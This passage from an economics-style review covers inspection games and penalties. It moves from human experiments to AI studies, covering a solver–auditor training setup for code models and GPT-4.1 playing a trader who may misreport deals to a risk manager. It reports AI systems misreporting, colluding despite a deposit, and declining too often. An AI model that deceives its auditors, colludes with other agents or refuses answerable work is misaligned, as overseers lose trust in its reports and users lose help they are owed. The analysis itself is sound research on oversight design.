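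The effect might not last among professionals. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) found that the 196 participants in this kind of game learned slowly, so experienced inspectors might come closer to the equilibrium. The inspectors also had little reason to be careful. According to the 2006 analysis, an unnecessary inspection cost them only ten cents, because their points were worth two cents each, while the potential thieves' were worth ten.

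*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 participants that changed the inspectors' rewards instead of the fine. In theory, larger rewards reduce crime without increasing inspections. Crime did fall, but inspections also increased. This supports paying checkers a larger share of forfeited bonds, since people seem to respond to their own rewards as well as their opponents'.

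The equilibrium predicts behaviour no better in a more complicated game. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) reports a pilot experiment with three players: a client who may offer a bribe, an official who may accept it and an inspector. The theory was partly right about the direction of average behaviour but wrong about the size of the effects and how individual players behaved.

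A checker may also hesitate to impose a large penalty. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) had participants act as judges who saw an imperfect signal of guilt. They punished less often when the fine was large and the signal was unreliable, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than about acquitting the guilty. This supports Polinsky and Shavell's warning that severe penalties can reduce the chance of conviction. Suppose doubling a bond from 1,000 to 2,000 makes checkers more reluctant, and the catch probability falls from 18 to 12 per cent. If detection cancels the gain, the threshold rises from 220 to only 273, instead of the 439 it would reach if the catch probability stayed at 18 per cent.

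### Evidence from real enforcement

Outside the laboratory, the evidence on inspections and fines is harder to interpret, because crime rates and policing affect each other and nobody knows how many offences go undetected. Friesen reports that in crime statistics, the probability of punishment generally has a larger effect than its severity, the opposite of what she found among students.

Studies of regulated firms give different results again. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that past fines deterred water pollution more than past inspections did. They measured fines by whether the regulator had fined any firm in the previous twelve months, so part of the effect may come from firms hearing about fines on others. That effect would help a checker with few audits, as long as it publishes its findings.

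Some regulators also adjust inspections to a firm's record. Cason and Gangadharan mention a study by Helland (1998) of American pulp and paper mills, where a violation led to more frequent inspections for one or two quarters. Eckert (2004) found a similar pattern at petroleum storage sites in Canada, where inspections slightly reduced later violations. With such data, researchers cannot see whether uninspected firms comply.

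### Training a solver and an auditor

In the inspection game that Agarwal and colleagues use to train language models, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to challenge. The solver gets some extra benefit Ω from a bad answer, which stands for habits that earlier training may have produced, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance. An audit that exposes a bad answer leaves the solver S worse off than it would be with a good one. The auditor earns R for each bad answer it catches, pays k for each audit and loses a further z for auditing a good answer. In equilibrium,

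share of bad answers = (k + z) / (R + z)

and

audit rate = Ω / S.

With R = 10, k = 1 and z = 2, a quarter of answers are bad. If Ω = 2 and S = 10, the auditor checks 20 per cent of answers. Doubling S halves the audit rate but leaves the share of bad answers the same, as in Tsebelis's paradox. Removing the deduction z for false alarms would cut the share of bad answers to 10 per cent, because the auditor would be more willing to check.

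Training does not in general settle at this equilibrium. Models change their behaviour gradually in response to rewards, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training to try to keep the models near a better outcome, in which the solver answers well and the auditor rarely intervenes. A controller chooses among eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, it measures the results on separate problems. It tends to choose the sets that have worked best, but occasionally tries those it has less data on.

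The measure of success gives 1 point for a correct solution the auditor accepts, 0.5 for an error the auditor catches and 0.1 for declining to answer. It deducts 0.3 for a false alarm and 1 for an error that nobody catches. These values guide the controller and differ from the rewards the models receive.

In the main experiment, the solver and the auditor both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open model for programming. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor can then write one test that it predicts the program will fail. Agarwal and colleagues compare the adaptive rewards with three alternatives that use the same number of training steps. The table gives the hallucination rate, which is the paper's term for the share of all samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program.

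| Training method | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|
| Adaptive method, at the start | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The adaptive method produced 52 per cent fewer incorrect programs than the best alternative. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, 56.75 per cent of its programs were incorrect, compared with 84 per cent under the simple reward, a relative reduction of 32 per cent.

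Part of this improvement came from declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the simple reward. It also scored worse than the untrained model on a version of the paper's measure of success. The balance it had learned between answering and declining did not suit the new problems. This kind of training can make a solver decline too often. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost every time.

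The results show that changing the rewards during training can help, but they come from a single training run for each method. The experiment did not vary the penalty on its own, so it does not show whether heavier penalties reduce auditing. The training software also runs the correct tests on every program, so rewards can depend on errors that the auditor misses, whereas a customs office has no such information about the containers it does not open.

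### A trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, vary the gain, the penalty and the audit rate directly. In their simulation, the language model GPT-4.1 plays both a trader who proposes deals and a risk manager who decides whether to approve them. The trader can attach four statements that the manager can check, including whether the deal is a hedge or a speculation and whether its risk is within the limit. The manager audits with a set probability, checking between one and four of the statements without error.

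The trader gains V if the manager approves a forbidden deal and loses L if an audit exposes it. The expected gain from misreporting falls to zero when the audit rate reaches V/(V + L), assuming that every audit detects the lie and ignoring the effort of writing the explanation. This is the threshold formula for cases where detection cancels the gain. Bańka and Chudziak varied V and L but kept the audit rate at 30 per cent.

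| Gain (V) | Penalty (L) | Audit rate needed | Audits that found a problem | Approved deals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

According to the formula, a 30 per cent audit rate is enough only in the last row. In the second row it is less than half the rate needed, so a trader who maximised its average payoff would misreport whenever it could. Yet problems were hardly more common there than in the last row. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the protocol withstands strong temptation. But the figures are at least as consistent with a model that mostly ignores the payoffs, in which case they are little evidence about deterrence.

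Statements had the largest effect in the experiment. The manager approved more than 96 per cent of borderline but permitted deals that came with statements, even with no audits. It approved at most about 9 per cent of such deals without statements. This is largely because, under its rules, the manager rejects unclear proposals that lack statements unless the figures are comfortably within the limits.

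Checking fewer statements seemed to make no difference to safety. The share of approved deals that broke the limits was 0.6 per cent when audits covered one random statement, 1.2 per cent when they covered two and 1.0 per cent when they covered all four. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to the deterrent effect of random checks. But audits of a single statement never found a problem, while audits of all four found one 26 per cent of the time. If the trader's reports were equally unreliable in both cases and each problem was visible in a single statement, single-statement audits should have found one at least 6.5 per cent of the time. Perhaps some problems appear only when the manager compares two statements. Either way, because the single-statement audits never found anything, they are weak evidence of deterrence.

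### What a penalty means to a model

A penalty works differently in these two experiments. Agarwal and colleagues use it in training, as a number that makes some behaviour less likely in future, and they say explicitly that the model need not reason about rewards. In the trading simulation, the penalty is part of the payoffs of a game the model plays, and losing does not change the model.

A model in training learns from a penalty only when it receives one, whereas a human importer can fear losing a bond without ever having lost one. This makes Becker's combination of rare checks and large penalties less suitable for training. If the checker audits one dishonest answer in a hundred, a batch of 100 dishonest answers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no penalty, and training on that batch reinforces dishonesty. After training, raising the penalty has no effect on a model that doesn't reason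 about it.

A model that reasons about a bond might follow the threshold formula more closely than people do, since it could calculate G* exactly. GPT-4.1 showed little sign of this, though it is far from the strongest model of late 2026. The simulated teams in *Breaking the Secret* had a deposit to lose, and the GPT agents still colluded in more than half of cases. But in many of the markets described earlier, the bond belongs to a person or company that runs the model, and experiments with people are better evidence of whether these owners respond to it.

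### How much of the mechanism the tests cover

None of these experiments combines a cheap check that decides which reports need closer attention, a costly verification and a bond posted in advance.

| Experiment | First check | Costly verification | What the agent can lose | Who sets the rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friesen | None | Random inspection | Part of the payment for taking part | Experimenter |
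| Cason and Gangadharan | The agent's record | Random inspection | Part of the payment for taking part | Experimenter |
| Rauhut and Junker | None | Inspection for a fee | Money earned beforehand | Other participants |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The auditor's test | Correct tests, run on every program | Reward in training | Experimenter |
| Bańka and Chudziak | Rules for unclear proposals | Random audit | Points in a simulation | Experimenter |

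The simplest prediction, that a higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty reduces violations, is the most reliable and held in most of the experiments with people. The main exception is weak penalties that increased violations. The exact trade-off predicted between detection and penalties did not hold, since students responded more to fines and prisoners more to detection. The experiment designed to find the predicted sharp threshold did not find it. Tsebelis correctly predicted that inspectors do less when penalties rise, but his prediction that crime stays the same was wrong, at least for inexperienced players.

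The cheap check is the least tested part of the mechanism. In the experiments with people, no agent could study a screening test and learn to avoid its flags. The calibration for the European insurer doesn't test this either, because it assumes that claimants don't change their behaviour.
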